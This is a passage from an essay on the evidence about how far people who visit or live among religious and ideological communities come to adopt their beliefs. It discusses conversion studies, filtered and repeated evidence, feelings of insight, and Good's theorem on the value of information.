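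The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Such estimates are shaky, because something else might affect both the number of arguments people think of and what they believe. Even so, most of the change in factual beliefs seems to have another cause. People may persuade themselves because sincerity helps them persuade others. There is weak evidence that debaters scored slightly better when their earlier beliefs happened to suit their assigned side. But in the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, the most convincing students had moved no more than the others.

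The point at which a person learns which side she is on may matter as much as what she does for that side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over an imaginary lawsuit. Some learned which party they would represent before reading about the case, and others learned afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, partners who knew beforehand were about $26,000 further apart on what a fair settlement would be. A later replication found an effect about half as large relative to the spread of the answers. The people who already knew their side probably read the case as advocates, noticing what helped them.

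### Practising a rival's best case

Someone who prepares the strongest case for a worldview she rejects, whether to publish it or to pass an ideological Turing test, is also putting her effort into one side. She should expect to find the view somewhat more plausible afterwards, though the effect of a single exercise is probably small. Raising a credence from 0.50 to about 0.54 multiplies the odds by about 1.15, and the same multiplication raises a credence of 0.10 only to 0.11.

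Repetition could shift her credence further. If ten such exercises each had this effect and none of it wore off, her credence would rise from 0.10 to about 0.32. That figure is unreliable, because the debating study followed people for only two days and they kept changing topics. But these experiments tested nothing close to spending months composing arguments for one rival view.

She also differs from the debaters because she had held a view for years before she began. If her credence rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the exercise may have misled her, or it may have corrected some of the bias from ten years of reading only her own side.

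She can make the first less likely by reading the evidence before she takes on the role of advocate, as did those of Babcock's negotiators who learned their roles only afterwards. After writing the rival's case, she can spend as long on the best reply to it, and wait until she has finished both to decide what she thinks. A debater could do this too, but it would be a poor use of her 15 minutes.

A contest makes all of this harder. A debater scores points by being persuasive, so she has little reason to dwell on the weakest part of her case except to hide it. Someone who wants to understand a view has good reason to examine its weakest part and ask its holders how they deal with it. Schwardmann and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to people trying to agree. They cite *Arguing to agree* (2015), in which Mark Felton and colleagues argue that a conversation aimed at consensus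 reduces people's bias towards their own side.

Consensus is safest when the two sides are evenly matched. Two people who disagree can compromise, and each has to justify the terms to the other. But a visitor to a community may be the only person there who doubts its doctrine, so if everyone wants to agree, she will have to change her view.

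## How often do communities convert the people who come to look?

Most visitors leave. Sociologists have counted the visitors to a few demanding religious groups and followed some of them for years, so there are rough figures for how many stay. Friendship is the usual explanation for why those few stayed.

### How friendship leads to belief

In early 1962 two graduate students began observing a small religious group on the West Coast of the United States. Its leader, whom they call Miss Lee, had come from Korea to teach that God would restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. This was the American beginning of the Unification Church, whose members the public later called Moonies after the founder, Sun Myung Moon. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, concluded that a full convert had to meet seven conditions:

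1. She has long felt acute tension, for example over a failed ambition or an unhappy marriage.
2. She tends to see her problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. She has found ordinary churches inadequate and is searching for something better.
4. She meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, an illness or a failure at college.
5. She forms an emotional bond with a member, or already has one.
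6. She has no close ties outside the group, or none that hold her back.
7. She sees committed members every day.

Someone who met the first six conditions would sincerely profess the doctrine, but it took daily contact to make her give the group her wages and all her spare time.

Affection usually came before agreement. Lofland and Stark describe the final step in conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee recalled that in Korea she "could not agree with the message intellectually", but she enjoyed the founder's company so much that she lived in his house until she decided the message was true. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he told an observer that she was still helping him resolve the problems he had found in the doctrine. He accepted the doctrine, in Cohen's sense, for weeks before he believed it.

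Miss Lee's first American convert was a housewife called Bertha. Two of Bertha's neighbours followed, then one neighbour's husband, then his workmate. All five professed belief for many months, but they committed themselves fully to the group only after Miss Lee moved in with that neighbour and her husband.

Ties outside the group could be just as strong an influence against converting. One newly married student was close to converting, but his wife tried to accept the doctrine and couldn't. He came in one night in tears and said he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to lose the last of his belief. His wife's embarrassment and Miss Lee's warmth would have been just as strong whether or not the group was right about 1967.

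Most of this evidence comes from people who had already converted. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how a sociologist can use a convert's story to explain her conversion when she tells it in terms she learned by converting. A believer may remember her old life as more miserable and aimless than it was, and some of the seven conditions may be standard parts of conversion stories rather than causes of conversion.

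In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark defends the study by arguing that he and Lofland had watched people before and during their conversions. Converts later said the doctrine had been central, but the two observers had seen it play a very minor part at first. This defence doesn't cover Bertha and her neighbours, who are among the main examples but had converted before the observation began. For them, Lofland and Stark had to rely on what people remembered, though they also questioned families, acquaintances and workmates.

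Later researchers doubted that all seven conditions were necessary. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips tested the model critically on a Buddhist movement. In *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, Greil and Rudy looked at several such tests, and in one of them only intensive interaction seemed essential. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland maintained that he had meant the model as an example of how to study one movement, not as a general theory.

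### Strangers at the door and friends at home

In *Networks of Faith* (1980), Stark and William Bainbridge used the records of Mormon missionaries to measure the role of friendship in conversion. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one attempt in a thousand led to a conversion. A referral from a Mormon raised the rate to 7% or 8%. When people met the missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, the rate was about 50%.

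This doesn't mean that having a Mormon friend makes a person 500 times as likely to convert. Mormons presumably invite the friends who already seem interested, and friends who aren't interested can say no.

In *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, Poulsen (2026) tried to make a better-controlled comparison, using weekly records from a mission in southern Brazil where he had once served. He compared weeks in which the same missionaries, working in the same area, taught more or fewer lessons with a local church member present. A hundred extra lessons with a member were associated with 1.58 more baptisms the following week, compared with 0.86 for a hundred extra lessons without one. The member's presence may not explain this difference, because, as Poulsen points out, missionaries may try harder to bring a member when they already expect a baptism.

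In Brazil, new friendships seemed to matter more than old ones, since more referrals from members were not associated with more baptisms. In Poulsen's model, 39% of the explained variation in baptisms came from who the missionaries were, and 16% came from everything he measured about what they did. So a visitor's chance of converting may depend partly on who greets her, which has no obvious connection with whether the doctrine is true.

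In the same records, an average pair of missionaries found about eight new people a week who agreed to a second visit, and baptised 0.22 people a week. That is a rough conversion rate of one baptism for every 37 people who agreed to a second visit.

Everton reports in *Networks and Religion* that many other studies have found that people join religious groups through someone they know. He also mentions exceptions, such as the Hare Krishnas, who made members cut their outside ties and so had nobody left to recruit through. Lewis (2014) adds in *Sects & Stats* that personal networks are not always the main way converts first encounter a new religion, and that a movement's pattern of recruitment changes as it develops.

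Studies of recruitment often start from the people who joined. Marc Sageman, whom Everton cites, found that 83% of the recruits to a global jihadist movement had joined through a social tie. That figure doesn't show how likely a jihadist's friend or relative is to join, because it leaves out those who didn't. Estimating a visitor's chance of converting likewise requires knowing what happened to everyone who came to look.

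### From a weekend to lasting membership

In the 1970s many people believed that hardly anyone who came to look at the Unification Church could resist it. The popular explanation was brainwashing, and some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith.

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's (1984) review of her book on the study, 10% had joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

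Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he gave psychological tests to participants in a 21-day series of workshops. Barker reports that there were 104 participants.

| Stage | London | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Stayed on after the first two days | not recorded | 29% |
| Joined | about 10% | 9% |
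| Still full-time members after two years | about 4% | not recorded |

Accounts of Barker's London figures differ. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of excerpts, includes one from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who says that fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were full-time members after a year. Another excerpt says that 8% joined for more than a week and under 4% remained after two years. The two accounts roughly agree on how few remained, but they differ too much on how many joined for rounding to explain it. The writers may have counted different people.

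Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Her numbers support that, but they don't show that the converts had good reasons for joining. A method that wins over only one person in 25 could work just as well if the doctrine were false.

A figure of 4% is also high enough to matter, given what members gave up. One of them, Matthew, had a good history degree from Cambridge and excellent career prospects, but he was working long hours on the street, handing out tracts and selling flowers. People would want to be warned if an ordinary weekend course had a one in 25 chance of leading to that.

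Most departures were voluntary, which suggests that beliefs people adopt in a group often fade. But the relationships that bring people into a group can also keep them there. Everton describes a doomsday group, studied by Stark and Bainbridge, that had formed mainly among relatives. Only 14% of the leaders' direct kin left, compared with two-thirds of the members who had no relatives in the group. Some of the kin may have stayed because they were more convinced, but leaving would also have meant losing their families.

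### Who chooses to come and who chooses to stay

Everyone in Barker's and Galanter's studies had chosen to attend, so the studies' conversion rates are too high to apply to the general public. In an excerpt in the same collection, Barker also looked at everyone who had visited one of the movement's centres in 1979, and by the mid-1980s at least 999 in every 1,000 of them were not members. People who signed up for a whole weekend were presumably more curious, lonelier or already more sympathetic than people who dropped in once.

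These rates may understate the risk for someone who plans to stay for months in any case. Most of Galanter's participants went home after two days, and she will stay past that point. Of the 29 who continued, 9 (about 31%) joined.

The 31% isn't a good guide either. Those who stayed on felt closer to the group than the early leavers and accepted more of its creed. Someone who stayed only because her research plan required it might be much harder to convert. To measure the effect of staying, Galanter would have had to choose at random who went home.

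Freedom to leave also lowers the conversion rate. A weekend visitor who feels herself being persuaded can go home the next day, and she then counts as someone the group failed to convert. A visitor who has rented out her flat and moved in for a year can't leave so easily.

Joining is an imperfect measure of belief. Galanter found that people who stayed beyond the first weekend but never joined believed in the church as much as the joiners did and felt as close to the group. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside it. The comparison is between roughly nine people and twenty, so the result could be a fluke, but it fits the student who left Miss Lee's group for his wife while he still thought Miss Lee's message was probably true.

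About 20% of those who attended left without joining but believed the doctrine as much as the 9% who joined. If that result isn't a fluke, counting members misses most of the people who came to find it plausible. Some of them may have already believed it when they arrived, since sympathetic people are more likely to stay on. Even so, going home without joining should give little reassurance to a visitor who worries about her beliefs changing, and not only about her career.

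### Observers who pretended to believe

Barker lived in Unification centres for days or weeks at a time and never joined. Everyone there knew she wasn't a member, and she noticed that they could talk to her about things they could not easily discuss with outsiders, whom they considered satanic, or with fellow members, who might report their doubts to the leaders. Her presence may have made it slightly easier for them to doubt.

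Observers who pretend to be converts have the opposite effect. In 1954 Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter arranged for observers to join a small group near Chicago under false pretences. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers who had waited together became more eager to win converts after the flood failed to come, which they attributed to cognitive dissonance.

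Some of the observers had joined the group by inventing supernatural experiences. To Martin's followers, strangers with remarkable stories must have seemed to be arriving just before the end of the world. The psychologists admitted in an appendix that this had probably strengthened the group's convictions. The group was so small that a handful of false converts made up a good part of its apparent success in winning people over.

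Thomas Kelly goes much further in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives. He argues that the group was seeking converts well before the predicted date of the flood, and that most members gave up both their beliefs and their recruiting soon after that date. He also reports that the researchers fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought on the events at the book's climax.

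If Kelly is right, the best-known study of belief surviving a failed prophecy partly reflects what psychologists did to a group of anxious people, so it can't show how a group behaves when nobody interferes. Martin herself did keep her faith, and said she received messages from space for decades afterward. A visitor who thinks of pretending to believe should consider how it might affect her hosts.

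According to Lofland and Stark, early members of the Unification Church used the same trick to recruit, finding most of their prospects by posing as seekers at other groups' religious gatherings.

### When a lottery decides who goes

None of these observers, covert or open, could tell what would have happened to the same visitors if they had stayed at home. Comparing the winners and losers of a lottery comes close to showing this, because the two groups are alike on average before the draw.

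Pakistan's government allocates places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 entrants in the draw for the 2006 pilgrimage. They did so some months after the winners came home. Going on the Hajj raised regular prayer in a mosque by about a quarter and nearly doubled fasting outside the obligatory month. It also made people less attached to local customs that many Muslims elsewhere do not share, such as using amulets.

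The pilgrims became more tolerant too. They thought better of Muslims from other countries and sects, were more supportive of education and jobs for women, and were more likely to see people of different religions as equal.

All the applicants were Muslims who wanted to go, so the study measures how much immersion changes people within a faith they already hold. Some of the change looks like learning. The pilgrims had gained little formal knowledge of Islam, but they knew more about how varied Muslims are, which is a good reason for someone from a Pakistani village to reconsider their views of foreigners. The extra prayer is harder to classify, because it may reflect greater confidence that God exists or just a habit picked up among a couple of million people who were all praying.

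University housing provides a similar experiment with politics. In *College Roommates Have a Modest but Significant Influence on Each Other's Political Ideology* (2021), Logan Strother and colleagues studied students whose universities had assigned them to live together. Students with more liberal roommates became more liberal than those with more conservative roommates. Students as a whole hardly became more liberal.

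The effect is modest, but nobody in the study was trying to convert anyone. The roommates had not chosen each other for their politics, so shared tastes can't easily explain why they grew more alike.

A housing office's choice of roommate is no evidence about tax policy, just as a debater's assigned side is no evidence about free movement. A student who can predict that her views will move towards those of whichever roommate she gets is therefore predicting an unwarranted change, unless the evidence is ambiguous in the way Dorst describes. But political ideology also includes values, and it is much less clear what would count as an unwarranted change in those. Living with someone might reasonably teach a student to care about things she didn't care about before.

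### A low average and a high risk

The studies that used a lottery or random assignment found mostly moderate effects. Fifteen minutes of preparation moved a debater by three or four percentage points, and a roommate had a modest influence on a student's politics. The Hajj changed some habits a good deal but did not change anyone's religion. Conversion is a much larger change, and the only figures for it come from people who chose to attend. About one in ten of those who spent a weekend with the Unification Church joined it, and about one in 25 was still a full-time member two years later.

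The same average change can reflect very different risks. Suppose 100 visitors arrive with a credence of 0.10 in a community's claim. If four of them leave at 0.90 and the rest don't change, the average rises by 0.032. It rises by the same amount if all 100 drift up to 0.132. In the first case, the visit is safe for 96 people but badly distorts the beliefs of the other four. In the second, everyone acquires a slight bias that no one is likely to notice. In the roommate study, the students' average position stayed about the same even though some moved left and others right.

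The risk of conversion is probably concentrated in a minority of visitors. If one visitor in ten had a 31% chance of becoming a lasting member and the other nine had a 1% chance each, the overall rate would still be 4%. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the risks of individual visitors. But the evidence suggests that the most vulnerable are those who have few close ties outside the group, are between jobs or cities, already like someone in the group, and see its members every day.

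Someone who moves in with a community to understand it can create several of these conditions for herself. She leaves her friends behind, makes new ones among the members, and sees them every day. She may still lack the long dissatisfaction and religious searching that Lofland and Stark found in their converts, and this lack may protect her. Barker also had a husband, a university post and colleagues waiting to read her results.

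Outside ties like these reduce the risk of recruitment, but they don't improve a person's judgement. The student who went home to his wife left because he loved her, and he would have left even if the prophecy had been true.

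## Why can the evidence heard inside a community mislead?

A visitor can also be misled when no one's affection is at stake. Suppose a careful newcomer judges each argument correctly, and her hosts treat her well and sincerely believe everything they tell her. She can still leave far too confident in their worldview, because her hosts determine which arguments she hears and how often.

### The arguments nobody mentions

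Suppose ten considerations bear on a community's claim. Each favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Five favour it and five count against it, but the members pass on only the five that favour it. This is filtered evidence, which people pass on because it supports a conclusion, leaving out whatever doesn't. Filtering can happen without dishonesty, because members naturally repeat the arguments that convinced them and have limited time to talk.

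The newcomer arrives with a credence of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and has met none of the ten considerations before. A favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she takes all five at face value, her odds become

1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84

which is a credence of about 0.46. But suppose she knows that there were ten considerations and that her hosts would have mentioned any others in their favour. Then she can infer that the other five count against the claim. Each of those has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, which exactly cancels one of the arguments she heard, so she should stay at 0.10.

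In practice nobody will tell her how many considerations there are, and the answer makes a large difference.

| Considerations in the pool | Withheld | Credence after hearing five in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.01 |

She breaks even when the pool is twice as large as the number of arguments she has heard. If she is unsure of its size, she can work out how likely she was to hear exactly five arguments for each size she thinks possible. Say she considers pools of 5, 10 and 20 equally likely. Averaged over the three, her chance of hearing exactly five is 9.3% if the claim is true and 9.5% if it is false. Her credence should therefore stay just below 0.10. (Averaging the three credences would give her 0.19, which is wrong, because a pool of five would rarely contain five favourable considerations.)

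All of this assumes that the members tell her everything they have. If they would have stopped at five anyway because it was getting late, she has learned only that at least five considerations favour the claim. With a pool of ten considerations, that should raise her credence to 0.20, but with a pool of a hundred, they could almost certainly have found five whether or not the claim was true, so she should stay at 0.10. A long-established community has probably had time to collect a large pool. So when she has no idea of the pool's size, she should give the number of arguments almost no weight and consider how good the best of them are.

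A newcomer may find even a community's best arguments unpersuasive, and this can count as evidence against its view. Hafer and Landa imagine Jill, who leans against abortion rights without being convinced. She talks to someone she considers one of the most thoughtful critics of abortion and finds none of the arguments persuasive. If she reasons as a Bayesian, she should now think abortion rights more defensible than before, because the best available case against them has failed to persuade her. In the example of the ten considerations, a community that could offer only three in its favour would lower the newcomer's credence from 0.10 to 0.02. But this inference works only if the newcomer has met the community's best advocates, and the people she happens to talk to may just be bad at explaining things.

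She can also look for the missing considerations. Critics and former members will know some of them. Current members will too, and she can ask them which objection bothers them most.

### Do people allow for what they can't see?

Many people fail to allow for a filter on the evidence they see, even when someone has explained it to them. For *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2020) ran computerised experiments at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each of them 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money by estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

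In one round the first number was 150, so the natural guess was "above" 100. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and withheld two numbers. It would have shown any number above 100, so the missing ones had to be 50, 70 or 90, and the sensible estimate for each was 70. The four visible numbers average 130, but adding two 70s lowers the average to 110. A comparison group, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, estimated 110 on average. Those who had to work out the missing numbers themselves estimated 119.

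Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected for the missing numbers completely or ignored them completely. Six practice rounds with feedback did not reduce the error, but an on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut it by about half. Many participants evidently could do the sum but hadn't thought to do it. They also neglected the missing numbers more when Enke made the visible ones harder to add up, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out. A newcomer who is busy learning a doctrine's vocabulary and the names of thirty members may similarly overlook the evidence they aren't hearing.

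She has a harder problem than the participants in Bonn, who knew exactly how many numbers there were and how the computer chose them. But people may be warier of a religious community than the participants were of a computer they had little reason to distrust.

Communities filter people as well as arguments. Suppose 100 migraine sufferers try a community's diet. Thirty feel better and stay, and the other seventy leave. A newcomer who questions every remaining member will hear of thirty recoveries and no failures, even if those thirty would have improved on any diet. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because people who choose well produce unusually good outcomes for others to see. If so,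 the newcomer should be most careful with testimonials from sensible people, because they will have given up whatever didn't work for them.

### Five arguments from one source

Repetition can mislead her even if nobody leaves anything out. Suppose she hears five arguments in a week, each from a different member, and all five restate one book. She has encountered only one consideration, so her odds should rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a credence of about 0.14. If she counts the arguments as five separate considerations, she arrives at 0.46 again. The members may not notice the repetition either, since each may draw on a different favourite chapter.

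Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. One group saw four independent estimates from equally reliable computers. The other group saw the first of these estimates and three averages, each calculated by an intermediary from the first estimate and one of the others.

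In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each number after the first was the average of that computer's own estimate and the first computer's 12. The group could have recovered the original four estimates with a little arithmetic. Averaging the four messages instead gives 9.88, which is too high because the 12 contributes to every message. The typical answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

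The true number was 10, so this time the mistake happened to bring people closer to it. Double counting makes people's estimates swing too far towards whatever the shared source reported. Over many rounds the errors would cancel out, because the first computer is as likely to be too low as too high. But a newcomer who visits only one community has no other rounds to cancel the error, and so moves too far towards the one book that its members have read.

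Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68. When they tripled the payments, people took longer to answer, but the median only fell to 0.65. With two computers and one intermediary, it fell to 0. Most people also answered correctly with all four computers if they saw both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference. For a newcomer, the nearest equivalent is to ask each member where they first heard their argument.

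DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled what happens when everyone in a group makes this mistake. People in the model keep revising their opinions in response to what others tell them. They treat everything they hear as new, although much of it repeats information they have already heard or supplied themselves.

For example, if five members each have one equally good piece of evidence, an ideal summary would give each piece a weight of 20%. But suppose four of them listen only to themselves and the leader, while the leader listens to everyone. In each round, they all move to the average of the opinions they have heard. They eventually agree, but the leader's original opinion contributes 38% of the consensus and each of the others' about 15%. The leader has more influence because everyone listens to him, though he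 knows no more than the others and may not be domineering.

Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested this experimentally in *Influential listeners* and found that a person's influence depended on listening to many people as well as on having many listeners. The original model therefore seems too simple, but a leader who hears everyone's troubles and gives everyone advice would be influential on either account.

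DeMarzo and colleagues' model also predicts that people's opinions on many issues will line up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics, so that anyone who knows a person's view on one issue can guess the rest. Years of conversation among the same people could produce this pattern even if the issues had nothing to do with each other. A newcomer who notices that members who are strict about diet are also strict about schooling and money may therefore mistakenly conclude that a deep principle connects the three.

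### When a claim becomes familiar

Repetition can make a statement sound true even to someone who correctly counts it only once as evidence. In what psychologists call the illusory truth effect, people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, known as fluency, for a sign of truth. The effect is smaller when people expect to encounter falsehoods, but a newcomer who has found her hosts kind and honest is unlikely to expect them.

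If a community recites its creed every morning, a newcomer will hear it 365 times in a year, but only the first recital can give her new information. Learning the community's language can also mislead her. In her first week she has to puzzle out what people mean. By her third month she follows them without effort, and she could easily mistake this for finding them more convincing.

### The pleasure of working it out

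A person can also find an idea more convincing because it came to her in a flash. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tried to produce this effect using moments of insight that gave no support to the claims being judged. They asked 300 people to judge statements in which one word was an anagram. Warren (2019), in an article for the British Psychological Society, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea", which is false because the islands belong to Australia. People who solved an anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, even when it was false, and the effect was strongest when they had an "aha!" moment as they solved it.

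Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues then tried the same thing with claims that nobody can easily check. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), they showed Americans statements with a scrambled word, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl", and asked them to rate each completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). On average, people rated claims at 7.21 if they reported an "aha!" moment and 6.35 if they didn't. The result was almost the same in a second sample, also of 1,500 people.

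Some of this gap might arise because people who already think free will is an illusion may find the word "illusion" faster. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore had some people solve the anagram separately and wait ten seconds before seeing the claim. Their average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 for those who solved the anagram as part of the claim, and was no higher than the rating from people who judged the claims before solving anything. The delay may not be the only reason for the lower rating, because the people who waited also had not completed the claim themselves.

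Ten seconds can be enough to remove a stray feeling of insight, but a community's teaching usually produces insights about the doctrine itself. In a good study group, the leader asks a question about a difficult passage and lets the newcomer work out the answer. When she does, she has discovered what the passage means, but she may feel she has also discovered that it is true. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be right solely because it came with a feeling of insight. Their example is an imaginary conversation in which Socrates asks Archimedes how he knows his answer, and Archimedes replies that he had a Eureka moment.

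What a person has been thinking about affects which insights she has. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers got people thinking about a theme, then gave them anagrams that looked like words related to it but had different solutions. Most of the "aha!" moments that followed were false. Luhrmann's magicians were similarly primed by their ritual about the sea. *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023) found that detailed warnings reduced false "aha!" moments but did not eliminate them.

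### Stopping too early

A false insight does little harm if people go on to check it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that they often don't, because they use the sense of clarity to decide when they have investigated enough. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal to stop, and the feeling that a subject now makes sense is a natural one. But relying on this "thought-terminating heuristic", as Nguyen calls it, makes people vulnerable. Someone who can make a system of beliefs feel clearer than it is can get them to stop investigating before they notice its flaws.

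Nguyen is mainly concerned with manipulators, who have an advantage because they can make a system as tidy as they like when it doesn't have to be accurate. But honest people could also make a doctrine clearer over the years without intending to, if they keep retelling the explanations that feel most satisfying and forget the awkward ones.

Stopping early also makes filtered evidence much more harmful. Hearing only the case for the doctrine at first doesn't matter if a newcomer means to hear the case against it later. But if the case for it seems to explain everything, she may never hear the other side. She won't feel that she has cut the inquiry short, because she thinks it has succeeded.

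### When clarity is a good sign

One objection is that real understanding also feels clear, and true ideas also come to people suddenly. A student who grasps why there are infinitely many prime numbers has an "aha!" moment, and nobody thinks she should trust the proof less because of it.

The evidence supports this reply, at least for problems with a definite answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) note that solutions to anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks are more likely to be correct when they come with a feeling of insight. False insights also tend to feel different. In *What about False Insights?*, correct solutions brought more pleasure and certainty, while incorrect ones more often came with surprise. A feeling of insight can therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1, and ignoring it completely would mean losing evidence.

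The feeling is less reliable when nobody can check the answer. McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The writers and physicists rated each idea's creativity from 1 to 7 that evening and again six months later.

| Ideas | Rating that evening | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
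| Writers, with an "aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an "aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers' "aha!" ideas lost much of their appeal to them over time, while the physicists' grew more appealing. McGuinness and colleagues suggest this may be because physicists mostly work on problems with a single answer, which they can compare with what they already know. Participants were rating the creativity of their own ideas, so the ratings are little direct evidence of whether the ideas were true. Even the writers still slightly preferred their "aha!" ideas six months later, so for them the feeling was exaggerated but still somewhat informative.

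A newcomer's insights into a religion or a political theory are probably more like the writers' ideas than the physicists'. A blind test like the wine taster's, on cases she hasn't already heard explained, would separate real understanding from the feeling of it. Suppose the community teaches that certain combinations of food bring on migraines, and her own headaches suddenly make sense to her. She could take the food diaries of people she has never met, with the attack dates removed, and try to pick out the bad days. If she does better than someone who has never heard of the doctrine, she has learned something about migraines. But she may do no better and still be able to explain every attack once she is told its date, in which case she has learned only how to produce explanations.

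If a doctrine makes no such predictions, she could at least check whether a rival doctrine, taught equally well, would give her the same feeling.

### The filter at home

The newcomer also formed her original credence of 0.10 from selected arguments. Her friends, her teachers and the journalists she read had limited time too, and they repeated the arguments that had convinced them. Enke observes that news sources and social networks often supply people with stories that fit what they already believe. In his experiment, a computer selected which numbers to show each participant based on that participant's first guess, and most people's home communities filter evidence in a rather similar way.

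Suppose she was once undecided about the claim, with a credence of 0.50. At home she heard the five considerations against it and none of the five in favour. She took them at face value, and her credence fell to 0.12. When she visits the community, she hears the five in favour, takes those at face value too, and returns to 0.50. That is the right credence, because she has now heard all ten considerations and they are evenly balanced. Her old friends will find such a large change of mind suspicious, but it corrects an error that they helped to cause.

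If she had followed the earlier advice about filtered evidence without considering what she had heard at home, she would have counted the same evidence twice. She would have inferred that her hosts were withholding five unfavourable considerations and lowered her credence to allow for them, but she had already heard those five at home. Her credence would have stayed at 0.12, and she would have thought she had correctly allowed for her hosts' bias.

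## Is it ever rational to refuse to engage?

The newcomer could correct her friends' bias only because she went to hear the other side. But if she is likely to misjudge what she hears, she might do better to stay at home. A well-known theorem seems to count against staying at home. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility, provided she responds to it correctly. Expected utility is the average value of a choice's possible results, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

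### What free evidence is worth

Suppose the visitor with migraines is deciding whether to adopt the community's diet. It would be worth £100 to her if it works and would cost her £50 in trouble if it doesn't. Her credence that it works is 0.2, so adopting it now has an expected value of 0.2 × £100 − 0.8 × £50, or −£20. Turning it down is worth £0, so she would turn it down.

She could read the clinical trial first. On the earlier figures, it has a 20% chance of raising her credence to 0.6, in which case the diet is worth £40 to her and she adopts it. It has an 80% chance of lowering her credence to 0.1, in which case she turns the diet down as before. Reading the trial is therefore worth 0.2 × £40, or £8.

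The proof works for any options and any evidence. Let E1 to En be all the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let V(a given E1) be the expected utility of option a once she has learned E1. If she decides now, she gets

max over a of ( P(E1) × V(a given E1) + ... + P(En) × V(a given En) )

and if she learns first, she gets

P(E1) × max over a of V(a given E1) + ... + P(En) × max over a of V(a given En)

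Choosing after she learns the result lets her pick the best option for each result, instead of one option to cover them all. Since she could still pick the same option every time, learning first can't be worse. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Graves extended the theorem to evidence a person is not certain of in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

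The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Looking is free.** It costs no money or time and closes off no other opportunity.
- **Looking doesn't alter what she is choosing between.** Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography until she finds out who the villain is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail in games, where other players' moves may depend on hers.
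- **She maximises expected utility.** Someone who dislikes risk more than this rule allows may prefer not to look.
- **What she might learn divides into separate possibilities, and she will know which one she has learned.**
- **She will update by Bayes' rule,** and knows this beforehand.

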